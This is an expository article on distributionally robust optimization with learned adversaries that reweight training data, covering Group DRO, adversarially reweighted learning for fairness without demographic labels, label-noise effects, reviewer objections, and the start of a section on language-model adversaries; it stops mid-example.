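# Learned adversaries that define the uncertainty set in robust training

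## Robust training as a game, and what a learned adversary changes

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to perform well across a set of data distributions, not only the one that produced the training data. Ordinary training assumes that the model will be used on the same kind of data it learned from, which is often not the case. For example, a translation system trained mostly on news articles may have to translate social media comments (Michel 2021, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*). DRO fixes the set of distributions in advance and minimizes the model's loss on the worst of them.

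The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how a newsvendor should choose a stock level knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Much of the later work finds the worst distribution with a formula or a convex solver. Since about 2020, several groups have instead trained a second model, usually a neural network, to find it, and this changes which distributions the first model becomes robust to.

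### Average loss and worst-case loss

Call the model that is supposed to become robust the learner. It has parameters $\theta$, and its loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ is $\ell(\theta; x, y)$. The training data are $N$ examples from a nominal distribution $p$. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard procedure, minimizes the average loss over those examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

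Average accuracy can hide rare failures. If 1% of the examples belong to an unusual group, a model can get all of them wrong and still score 99%.

DRO replaces this average with the highest expected loss under any distribution $q$ in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ (some papers say "ambiguity set"):

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$ is the learner's mean loss on data drawn from $q$. This is a game between two players. The adversary picks $q$ to push the loss up, and the learner adjusts $\theta$ to bring it down. If the distribution that the model eventually meets lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss there.

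How useful the bound is depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, DRO is hopeless. Michel gives the example of a two-class task where the new distribution swaps the probabilities of the two labels, so whatever a model learned from the old data is exactly wrong. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore require the set to be large enough to contain the test distributions of interest, but small enough to leave out distributions on which no model could do well.

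### Weights in place of distributions

Many of these methods never need to construct $q$ itself. They work with the likelihood ratio $r = q/p$, the weight that turns an average over the training data into an average under $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[r\,\ell]$$

To describe a distribution, $r$ must be nonnegative and have mean 1 under $p$. Without the condition on the mean, an adversary could inflate the loss by multiplying every weight by ten. In a training set of $N$ examples, example $i$ has weight $r_i$ and makes up a share $r_i/N$ of the total. An example with weight 5 counts as if it appeared five times.

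An adversary that reweights the data can change how often a given sort of image occurs but can't produce an image that isn't in the data, because the ratio exists only where $p$ puts some probability. Sets based on transport distances, which measure how far probability mass has to move, do allow new points. However, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, object that the worst cases in such sets are typically discrete, whereas the distribution behind real data is typically continuous.

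The classical choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ is a nonparametric ball, meaning every distribution within a fixed divergence of $p$, whatever its form. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence the condition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_p[r \log r] \le \kappa$$

which is zero when every weight equals 1 and grows as the weights spread apart. The radius $\kappa$ is adjustable. As Kuhn and colleagues note, shrinking it to zero leaves only the reference distribution, and DRO becomes ordinary training again.

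Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the ratio itself. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the CVaR set at level $\alpha$ as all weightings in which no example has a share above $1/(\alpha N)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, no example may count more than ten times. The worst case then puts the full permitted weight on the tenth of the data with the highest losses and nothing on the rest. An equivalent form does away with the adversary and leaves a single threshold $\eta$ to optimize:

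$$\min_{\eta} \; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0)$$

Either a hard limit or a penalty can keep the adversary near $p$. A KL penalty subtracts $\tau \cdot \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ from the adversary's objective, so a higher temperature $\tau$ penalizes divergence from $p$ more strongly. Michel and colleagues chose a penalty for their neural adversary because projecting such a model back onto the KL ball is itself a difficult optimization problem.

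The KL ball, the CVaR cap and the penalty all control how far the weights may move, regardless of what the examples look like.

### Groups labelled in advance

When someone already knows which groups are at risk, there is a much more direct way to build the set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that every training example carries a group label and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain all mixtures of the $m$ groups. Expected loss is linear in the mixture proportions, so the worst mixture always consists of a single group, and the problem reduces to

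$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \{1,\dots,m\}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_g}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. This is Group DRO. Its adversary consists of $m$ numbers, the current weights on the groups. Each training step multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and then takes a gradient step on $\theta$ in proportion to the weight of the sampled example's group. An earlier algorithm jumped to the worst group at every iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings; they credit the gradual update with both the stability and the convergence guarantee, which holds for convex losses.

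The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the test group where the model does worst. The same two image benchmarks appear throughout this literature.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background.

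In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the misleading cue. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

With the settings that did best on validation data, ERM reached 97.0% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 63.7% on the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9%. These gains depended on strong regularization or early stopping. When trained to convergence under standard settings, both methods scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, because once a network fits every training example, group DRO has no group with a high training loss to emphasize.

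Group DRO is the reference point for what follows. It uses group labels, and a learned adversary is meant to work without them.

### Why the free adversary looks only at the loss

Take an adversary that may give each example any weight it likes, subject only to the KL penalty. It maximizes

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ell] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

To find the best $q$, define a candidate

$$q^*(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)\,e^{\ell(\theta;x,y)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]$$

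where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\ell = \tau \log(q^*/p) + \tau \log Z$. Substitute this for $\ell$ in $J$, and the two terms in $\log p$ cancel:

$$J(q) = \tau \log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $q = q^*$. So the worst case is $q^*$, proportional to $p \cdot \exp(\ell/\tau)$, and its penalized value is $\tau \log Z$.

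On a training set, each example's weight is therefore proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$. The weight depends on the picture, text and label only through the loss, so a rare bird and a clerical error with the same loss get the same weight. A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the few highest losses, and a high one brings the weights closer to ERM's uniform weights. CVaR behaves the same way, but with a threshold instead of KL's exponential.

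Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, worked out how badly this can go in classification. Suppose the loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the error rate is $e$. The free adversary's best value is then

$$\tau \log\big(1 - e + e \cdot e^{1/\tau}\big)$$

where $e^{1/\tau}$ is the exponential function. This rises when the error rate rises and falls when it falls, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing the ordinary error rate. All that machinery, and the best classifier is the one that ERM was already after. Hu and colleagues prove the equivalence for hard divergence balls too, so long as the worst-case error stays below 100%.

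Practical training uses a smooth stand-in for the error count, such as cross-entropy, which distinguishes bad errors from mild ones. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that a solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss that reacts more strongly to outliers. This may be harmful when some recorded labels are wrong (label noise), because a classifier that correctly disagrees with a wrong label incurs a high loss on that example.

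*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the most favourable distribution in a divergence neighbourhood instead of the worst. This lowers the weight of high-loss examples, on the assumption that they are more likely to have wrong labels, whereas training on the worst distribution raises it. Which approach is right depends on whether the high losses come from neglected groups or from bad labels, which can't be determined from the loss values alone.

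### What a limited class of weights does

If the weights must be a function from a limited class, the adversary can choose only from a family of distributions. In the rearranged formula for $J$, only the term $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$ depends on $q$, so the adversary's best choice is the member of that family closest in KL divergence to $q^*$, the unrestricted worst case. Michel and colleagues use essentially this identity to train their generative adversary. How closely the adversary can match $q^*$ depends on the family.

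The simplest limited class divides the data into regions and gives every example in a region the same weight. Let region $g$ contain $n_g$ examples with mean loss $R_g$. Because they share one weight $w_g$, their total contribution to the weighted loss is $n_g w_g R_g$, exactly as if each of them had loss $R_g$. The derivation above then goes through unchanged with $R_g$ in place of $\ell$, and gives

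$$w_g \propto \exp(R_g/\tau)$$

Hu and colleagues obtain this formula for user-supplied groups, with the temperature set to meet a fixed KL budget. The exponential now acts on an average loss, which barely changes when one example in an otherwise easy region has a very high loss.

An example with 100 training points shows the effect. Suppose that $\tau = 1$ and that, at some moment in training, 80 ordinary points have a loss of 0.1 each, 10 points from a minority group have a loss of 2 each, and 10 mislabelled points, scattered among the ordinary ones, have a loss of 3 each.

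The free adversary weights each point by the exponential of its loss. An ordinary point gets $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$, a minority point $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and a mislabelled point $e^{3} \approx 20.09$. Multiplying by the counts gives totals of 88.4, 73.9 and 200.9. The ordinary points therefore get about 24% of the weight, the minority points 20% and the mislabelled points 55%, so the learner is mostly trained to fit wrong labels. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ would be worse, because it would put all of the weight on the ten mislabelled points.

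If the adversary's only input is whether a point lies in the minority region, it cannot distinguish the 10 mislabelled points from the 80 ordinary ones, since both groups lie outside that region. Those 90 points have a mean loss of $(80 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 3)/90 \approx 0.42$, so each gets a weight of $e^{0.42} \approx 1.53$ before normalization, compared with 7.39 for a minority point. The ordinary points then receive about 58% of the total weight, the minority points 35%, and the mislabelled points 7%, down from 10% under ERM.

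The second adversary stays closer to the uniform weighting than the free adversary does, with a KL divergence of about 0.23 against 0.80, but this doesn't fully explain the difference between them. Raising the free adversary's temperature to about 1.83 brings its divergence down to the same 0.23, and it then gives 51% of the weight to the ordinary points, 18% to the minority and 31% to the mislabelled points. No temperature changes this preference for mislabelled points over the minority, because a free adversary always ranks a loss of 3 above a loss of 2. Shrinking a nonparametric ball therefore makes the weighting milder without changing which points it favours.

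The difference grows as training proceeds. Suppose the learner reduces its loss on the minority to 0.4 while the other losses stay the same. The region-based adversary returns to almost uniform weights, with about 10% on the minority, because the problem it could detect is gone. The free adversary now puts 66% of its weight on the mislabelled points and keeps weighting them heavily until the learner has memorized them.

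### When the restriction fails

The good result above depends on an arrangement of the data that nobody can take for granted. Two changes to the example undo it.

Suppose first that the mislabelled points share a visible feature, such as a watermark on the images of the one careless annotator who labelled them. An adversary that can detect both the watermark and the minority region distinguishes three regions, with constant losses of 0.1, 2 and 3, and reproduces the free adversary's weights exactly. If it can detect only the watermark, it puts 62% of the weight on the mislabelled points and 4% on the minority, which is a worse outcome than with no restriction.

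In the other case, the mislabelled points are scattered as before, but the adversary's inputs don't distinguish the minority from the other points. All 100 points then form one region, every weight is 1, and training reduces to ERM. The restriction stops the adversary from upweighting the minority as well as the noise, so the minority gets 10% of the weight, half of what the free adversary gave it.

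| What the adversary can use | Ordinary (80) | Minority (10) | Mislabelled (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point's own loss, τ = 1 | 24% | 20% | 55% |
| Each point's own loss, τ ≈ 1.83 | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| Minority region or not | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| Minority region and a feature shared by the mislabelled points | 24% | 20% | 55% |
| Only the feature shared by the mislabelled points | 34% | 4% | 62% |
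| Nothing that separates the points (same as ERM) | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The shared feature can be something more ordinary than a watermark. In Waterbirds the groups are combinations of label and background, so an adversary needs the label as an input to find them. But a landbird on land that is mislabeled "waterbird" falls in the same group as a real waterbird on land. From the proportions given earlier, the training set has roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. If 2% of them are mislabeled, about 70 wrong examples join a group with 56 genuine members. An adversary whose only inputs are label and background can't distinguish the two, though it will at least not upweight the mislabeled examples that fall in the large groups.

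The limited class therefore needs to fit the failures that occur in practice. Hu and colleagues ran an early test of tied weights, using linear classifiers on four datasets where the groups were subcategories of the classes. They scored each method by its error under the worst shift in subcategory frequencies. On all four datasets, the free adversary had a higher mean error than ERM, and the adversary with one weight per subcategory had the lowest. On a letter-recognition dataset, the error was 60.1% for the free adversary, 52.1% for ERM and 43.0% for the adversary with one weight per subcategory. However, that last method's ordinary error on the same dataset was 34.2%, compared with 17.5% for ERM. The test also used the same subcategories for training and scoring, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the user picks the wrong groups.

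Sagawa and colleagues reran Group DRO on CelebA without the gender label, replacing it with a label for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. This produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. This suggests that the regions needn't match the real groups exactly, at least when one of the inputs is a decent proxy.

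### Four things that fix the effective set

The uncertainty set of a neural network adversary is hard to write down, unlike that of a region-based adversary. The distributions the network can produce for the learner in practice depend on choices that look like engineering details.

The function class sets the adversary's capacity, which is the range of weightings it can express. A linear function of a few features can raise the weight of a broad region. A network large enough to memorize the training set can assign every example its own weight, so it can represent $q^*$ exactly, and its uncertainty set is again the nonparametric one even though the adversary is nominally parametric. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) addresses this by limiting how much information the weighting function may carry, but notes that the scheme can still break down if the adversary separates the mislabelled points.

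The groups an adversary can pick out depend on its inputs as well as its capacity. A linear adversary can pick out different groups depending on whether it sees raw pixels, the learner's internal features or a table of demographic attributes. Adversarially reweighted learning, a 2020 method for tabular data, relies on neglected groups being "computationally identifiable", meaning that some function in the adversary's class can identify their members from the adversary's inputs.

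The penalty then determines how much weight the adversary puts on the regions it can find, so a badly chosen temperature $\tau$ can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen adversary class. In the 100-point example, the region-based adversary gives the minority 13% of the weight at $\tau = 5$ (close to ERM), 35% at $\tau = 1$, and 72% at $\tau = 0.5$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, which is the weight Group DRO would give the minority with the same two groups.

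Lastly, all of the formulas above describe an adversary that has finished optimizing. In practice it takes one or a few gradient steps between the learner's updates, and the target keeps moving. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, let the adversary take extra steps in a toy problem and found that worst-group accuracy fell, more so for larger adversaries. They attribute this to large adversaries drifting towards the nonparametric solution when given enough time. If they are right, incomplete training is part of what keeps the set narrow. Incomplete training also weakens the guarantee that motivated DRO, because the worst-case loss bounds the loss on every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ only if the adversary has found the worst case, and a partly trained adversary may be far from it.

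## A linear adversary on tabular data (adversarially reweighted learning, 2020)

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains one of the smallest adversaries in this literature, a linear function of an example's features and label. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, designed it to make models fairer to neglected demographic groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to them. This information is often missing for legal reasons. US lenders, for example, must treat applicants fairly but generally may not ask for their race or sex.

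The goal is max-min fairness, a principle from the philosopher John Rawls. If $U_s(\theta)$ is the learner's utility for group $s$ (its accuracy there, say), the best learner solves

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{s} \; U_s(\theta)$$

This principle permits gaps between groups. A parity criterion, which requires equal performance, can improve because the model gets worse for the better-served groups, and Lahoti and colleagues consider that often unreasonable in areas such as healthcare. If a loss replaces the utility, the principle gives the same problem that Group DRO solves, but without group labels.

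### Groups that a function can pick out

ARL relies on unobserved group membership being correlated with something in the data, as race is with postcode. Computational identifiability formalizes this idea. Given a family $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that return 0 or 1, a subgroup $S$ is computationally identifiable if some $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ has $f(x,y) = 1$ exactly when $(x,y)$ is in $S$.

Lahoti and colleagues credit the notion to a 2017 paper by Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum. That paper introduced multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies within every subgroup that a given family of functions can pick out. Work in that line generally assumes that the protected features are among the inputs and tries to close the gaps between groups. ARL removes the protected features, gives the function the label $y$ as an extra input, and tries to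 improve results for the worst-off group.

A toy example in the paper shows why this might work. Two groups of points lie in a plane, and a simple boundary separates the classes within each group. A single classifier trained on all the points makes most of its errors on one group, and those errors cluster at the bottom of the plot among the positive labels. A function of position and label can describe that region without using group membership. Errors caused by wrong labels would be scattered across the plot, so a simple function couldn't pick them out.

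### The objective and its weights

The adversary computes a score from the features and label and passes it through a sigmoid, which gives a number $f_\psi(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. ARL turns these numbers into weights and plays the game

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\psi \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \lambda_i = 1 + N\,\frac{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j} f_\psi(x_j,y_j)}$$

The two models alternate training steps. The learner lowers the weighted loss while the weights are fixed, then the adversary raises it while the learner is fixed. Dividing by the sum prevents the adversary from scaling up all the weights equally and guards against exploding gradients. The added 1 keeps every example in the training loss.

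The formula fixes the average weight. Call the second term $r_i$. It is never negative, and its mean is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} N\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j} = 1$$

so $r$ is a likelihood ratio and defines a distribution $q$, the one the adversary has chosen. The mean of $\lambda_i = 1 + r_i$ is therefore 2, and the average weighted loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] + \mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\right)$$

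The factor of 2 only rescales the gradient. In effect, the learner trains on an equal mix of the original data and the adversary's distribution, so every example keeps at least half the share it has under ERM.

ARL has no KL penalty and no radius. If the adversary were free to choose any weights, it would put all of $q$ on the single example with the highest loss, which would then get about half of the training weight. A linear score only partly prevents this. When all the scores are very negative, the sigmoid behaves like an exponential, and scaling up the coefficients moves $q$ towards whichever example scores highest. Lahoti and colleagues encode each category as its own column, which lets a linear adversary score any one combination of categories highest.

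In practice, the trained adversary fell far short of this. On census data, the weights formed two clusters, one near 1 and one near 4. Since the mean weight was 2, about a third of the examples must have had weights near 4.

### Results on three datasets

The experiments used three tabular datasets to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult, 40,701 US census records), whether a law student passes the bar exam (LSAC, 27,479 students), and whether a person is rearrested within two years (COMPAS, criminal records of 7,215 people). The learner was a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the data and used them only to score the results. They tuned every method for overall performance without looking at groups, and gave the competing methods extra hidden units to make up for the adversary's parameters.

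They measured utility by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5.

One baseline was the 2018 DRO method of Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang, which protects every possible group above a chosen size, whether or not a simple function can describe it. The other was inverse probability weighting, which, unlike DRO, uses each example's group membership. It weights each example by the inverse of the frequency of its group, or of its combination of group and class label. The table shows the second variant. All numbers are averages over ten runs.

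| Dataset | Method | Overall AUC | Lowest group AUC | AUC of smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ERM | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Adult | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| Adult | Inverse probability | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| Adult | ARL | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | ERM | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| LSAC | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| LSAC | Inverse probability | 0.799 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
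| LSAC | ARL | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | ERM | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| COMPAS | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| COMPAS | Inverse probability | 0.727 | 0.678 | 0.764 |
| COMPAS | ARL | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

The strongest evidence for ARL comes from the Adult dataset. ARL raised the lowest group AUC by 1.4 points and the AUC of the smallest group, Black women, by almost 7 points, while also raising overall AUC. But AUC rose much more for white women (0.881 to 0.927) than for white men (0.879 to 0.881), the group with the lowest AUC after ARL training.

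On LSAC, ARL raised the lowest group AUC by less than a point over ERM. On COMPAS, ARL lowered it from 0.674 to 0.658, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as no notable difference. Both variants of inverse probability weighting did slightly better than ERM on COMPAS (0.678 and 0.679), so other ways of reweighting the same data avoided the drop.

The large margins over DRO are weaker evidence than they look, because a method could beat DRO on LSAC and COMPAS without improving on ordinary training. DRO did much worse than ordinary training on both datasets, and worse still when tuned by its inventors' procedure (0.638 and 0.572 for the lowest group).

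### What the adversary picked out

The adversary is supposed to find regions where the model makes errors on a disadvantaged group. On the Adult dataset, it gave high weights to misclassified people, as intended, but also to correctly classified high earners, though not to correctly classified low earners. This suggests that it picked up a broader pattern. Lahoti and colleagues call this an interesting side effect that addresses class imbalance, since only 23% of the examples are high earners.

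A linear score makes this side effect hard to avoid. Suppose the only feature is whether a person looks like a high earner. The score then adds one number if the person looks like a high earner and another if they are one. The learner misclassifies people who have exactly one of these properties. For both kinds of mistake to score above the correctly classified low earners, both numbers must be positive. People with both properties then score highest of all, although the learner classifies them correctly. In this simplified setting, a linear adversary can only raise scores along one direction in the data, so it can't isolate the learner's mistakes.

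Much of the gain on Adult may therefore come from rebalancing the two classes. Other results in the paper support this. When the adversary was given only race and sex, the smallest group's AUC was 0.879, barely above ERM's 0.875. Adding the label raised it to 0.907. Inverse probability weighting rose from 0.883 to 0.932 when its weights took the label into account. The features also contributed, since the standard adversary, which is given the features and label but neither race nor sex, reached 0.942.

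Lahoti and colleagues also varied the share of high earners among the women in the training data. When it was 10%, the adversary weighted the high-earning women far more heavily than the other women, and the difference shrank as the share grew. So the weights depend on the composition of a group even though the adversary isn't given group membership, at least when that composition shows up in the labels.

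On COMPAS, the choice of adversary inputs had the opposite effect. The lowest group AUC was 0.681, slightly above ERM, when the adversary received race, sex and the label, but 0.658 when it received the other features and the label. Both versions used the same formula and learner, so the drop came from the regions the adversary could upweight using the other features.

To check whether the groups were identifiable, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the features and label. Its accuracy for race was 0.94 on LSAC and 0.90 on Adult, but only 0.61 on COMPAS. For sex, its accuracy was 0.84 on Adult, 0.78 on COMPAS and 0.58 on LSAC.

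The paper offers this as an explanation of its main results, because race is predictable on the two datasets where ARL helped and much less so on COMPAS. But accuracy is a poor measure of how predictable race is. If 90% of the people in a dataset are white, a rule that always answers "white" scores 0.90 without telling the groups apart. The paper doesn't report this baseline, so the high scores for race may reflect little more than a large white majority.

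The low score on COMPAS is also open to question. In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) predicted race with 72% accuracy on a version of COMPAS, using a neural network that didn't see the label. Their version has about 6,000 people and they may have prepared it differently, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the data may contain information about race that a linear function misses. If so, a richer family of functions could identify the groups, and ARL didn't find them partly because its adversary was linear.

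### Label noise

The main argument for ARL over a nonparametric ball is that an unconstrained adversary tends to upweight mislabelled points. Lahoti and colleagues tested this on Adult by flipping the labels of a random fraction of the training examples, keeping the test set clean, and measuring the AUC for women. For DRO, they set the minimum protected group size to 20% of the data.

ARL and DRO performed nearly the same until the fraction of wrong labels reached 0.2. Beyond that, DRO's performance dropped substantially. ARL also got worse with more noise, but not as sharply.

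This is a modest result, given that random flips spread the wrong labels evenly, which suits a limited adversary best. The reason may be that the adversary takes the label as an input. With 23% high earners, flipping a fifth of all labels turns about 15% of the dataset into false high earners and leaves about 18% as true ones, so some 46% of the examples labelled "high earner" are wrong. An adversary that gives more weight to examples with that label therefore also gives more weight to wrong labels, however simple its function is.

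Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy labels also explain the results on COMPAS, where the recorded outcome is rearrest and earlier work had criticized the labels as noisy. They suggest that DRO loses a lot of performance because it focuses on the noise, while ARL's performance changes little because it can't identify a pattern in the noise. They didn't test this explanation on COMPAS.

In a companion test, they changed the proportion of women in the training data instead of the labels. ARL beat both DRO and ERM at every proportion. This fits the rest of the evidence, which is more favorable to ARL for rare groups than for wrong labels.

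### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS published the reviews of *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) on its page for the paper. One reviewer noted that nothing in the method forces the adversary to find coherent regions, so it may pick out outliers unless it learns a smooth function. The reviewer asked whether this happens with anything more complex than a linear layer, and whether that was why the linear adversary had worked best.

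Lahoti and colleagues agreed with the diagnosis. They replied that a more expressive adversary can upweight finer regions but risks overfitting to outliers. They promised experiments on how the adversary's complexity affects the smoothness of what it learns, and suggested checking the distribution of the weights in the meantime. The published paper repeats the warning and reports that a linear adversary did best on these small datasets, but it contains no experiment that varies the adversary's capacity. The suggested check is also limited, because a histogram shows how many examples have high weights but not whether those examples lie near one another.

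So the paper did not test the most important claim for choosing an adversary, that a small one makes training focus on real groups and a large one makes it focus on noise. The argument about linear scores gives one reason to believe this claim, because an adversary that can't isolate the learner's mistakes can't isolate wrong labels either.

The results on COMPAS drew the sharpest criticism. A reviewer was surprised that race could not be identified from prior records and arrests, which are known to be racially biased. The reviewer worried that if the method misses race in criminal justice, it may miss the important groups in many other applications. The meta-review published by NeurIPS (2020) called the lack of a clear explanation "of critical importance", since researchers use COMPAS as a benchmark. Lahoti and colleagues answered that they had not formally studied the question. Their accuracy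 of 0.61 agreed with earlier work, and they believed that the data contain some demographic signal but too little to predict the groups well.

The same reviewer asked how anyone could tell in advance whether the identifiable groups include the ones they care about. The reply was that a practitioner might have group labels for a small validation set and could inspect the learned weights on it, or might know that a feature such as skin tone is visible in the images. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the demographic data the method was supposed to do without.

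A different reviewer wanted to see DRO on a dataset where it works. Lahoti and colleagues conceded that DRO, unlike ARL, is guaranteed to cover every group above the chosen size, and that ARL can only help groups its adversary can identify. They suggested combining the two ideas in future research.

### Later comparisons

Several later papers compare ARL with other methods. The four discussed here changed the setup too much to count as replications, and their results depend heavily on what they measured and how they chose the final model.

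The most favourable evaluation of ARL is *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* by Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), who compared 14 classifiers on four datasets with sex as the protected attribute. They measured accuracy and the average difference in true and false positive rates between men and women. They judged ARL one of four consistently good methods and were surprised at how well it did without seeing anyone's sex. They looked for features that might have served as proxies for sex and found no obvious ones.

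The results for individual datasets are less impressive. ARL was stable and fair on a law school dataset and a diabetes dataset, but plain logistic regression and random forests also came close to equal error rates there. The two census tasks had more unfairness to correct. ARL's fairness varied from run to run when predicting public health coverage, and it failed to equalize error rates when predicting employment. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that checking such a method before and after deployment still requires demographic data.

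Kenfack and colleagues ran the original code with logistic regression as the learner and found that ARL made little difference. On Adult, the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 0.173 with ARL and 0.171 without it, with almost the same accuracy. On COMPAS, the corresponding gap between racial groups was 0.290 with ARL and 0.285 without it. These are parity measures, which ARL doesn't try to improve. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also notes that better worst-case performance doesn't guarantee smaller gaps, although some studies find that it helps with equalized error rates. The comparison therefore shows that ARL is no substitute for a parity method, but it provides little evidence about whether ARL improves worst-case performance, which is its goal.

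The other two papers did measure the worst group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, found ARL almost indistinguishable from ERM on four datasets:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | ARL |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.20% | 80.11% |
| Law School | 74.49% | 74.78% |
| COMPAS | 63.20% | 63.27% |
| CelebA | 89.77% | 89.84% |

(The numbers are much higher than for the blond men in the usual CelebA benchmark because the groups here are demographic.) Two choices limit what this table can show. Their adversary had a hidden layer of 32 units, although a linear one had worked best in the original paper. They were also studying fairness that doesn't reduce overall performance, so they took each method's model from the epoch whose average loss was closest to that of a fully trained ERM model. That rule hides the benefit of a method that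 helps the worst group by giving up some average performance. However, ARL had raised both overall and worst-group AUC on Adult, and this table shows no comparable improvement.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, used the opposite stopping rule. They ended training when the worst group's results on validation data stopped improving, which requires group labels for the validation set. Under that rule, ARL raised worst-group performance but lowered overall performance considerably. On COMPAS, the worst group's AUC rose from 41.1% to 44.3%, while overall AUC fell from 64.3% to 56.2%. On a large insurance dataset, the worst group gained 0.7 points and overall AUC fell by 4.5.

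DRO's results were almost the same as ARL's throughout. On COMPAS, DRO reached 44.2% for the worst group and 56.1% overall, and on hospital records the two methods were within 0.2 points on both measures. ARL's large advantage over DRO in the original paper does not appear here, though Luo and colleagues don't state what kind of adversary they used for ARL.

Even the improved COMPAS score is below 50%, so for the worst-off group the model ranked people less accurately than random ordering would. Luo and colleagues counted age as a protected attribute along with race and sex, which may help explain why their worst group's score is so much lower than any group's in the original experiments.

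## A language model as the adversary (parametric DRO, 2021)

ARL's adversary relies on the columns of a table, and text has no ready-made columns. For text classifiers, Michel and colleagues proposed using a language model as the adversary, since it assigns a probability to any sentence. The uncertainty set in their method, parametric DRO, contains the distributions that such a model can express and that stay close to the training distribution.

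Let $q_\psi(x,y)$ be a generative model of inputs and labels together. The game is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\psi:\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)\,\le\,\kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}[\ell]$$

A nonparametric KL ball has the same bound $\kappa$. Parametric DRO also requires $q$ to be a distribution that the model produces for some setting of $\psi$, so the form of the model determines which shifts the learner is trained against.

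### The same bound with and without a restricted family

Suppose the data come from a standard normal distribution, $p = N(0,1)$, the loss is $x^2$, and $\kappa = 0.5$. Without any shift, the expected loss is 1.

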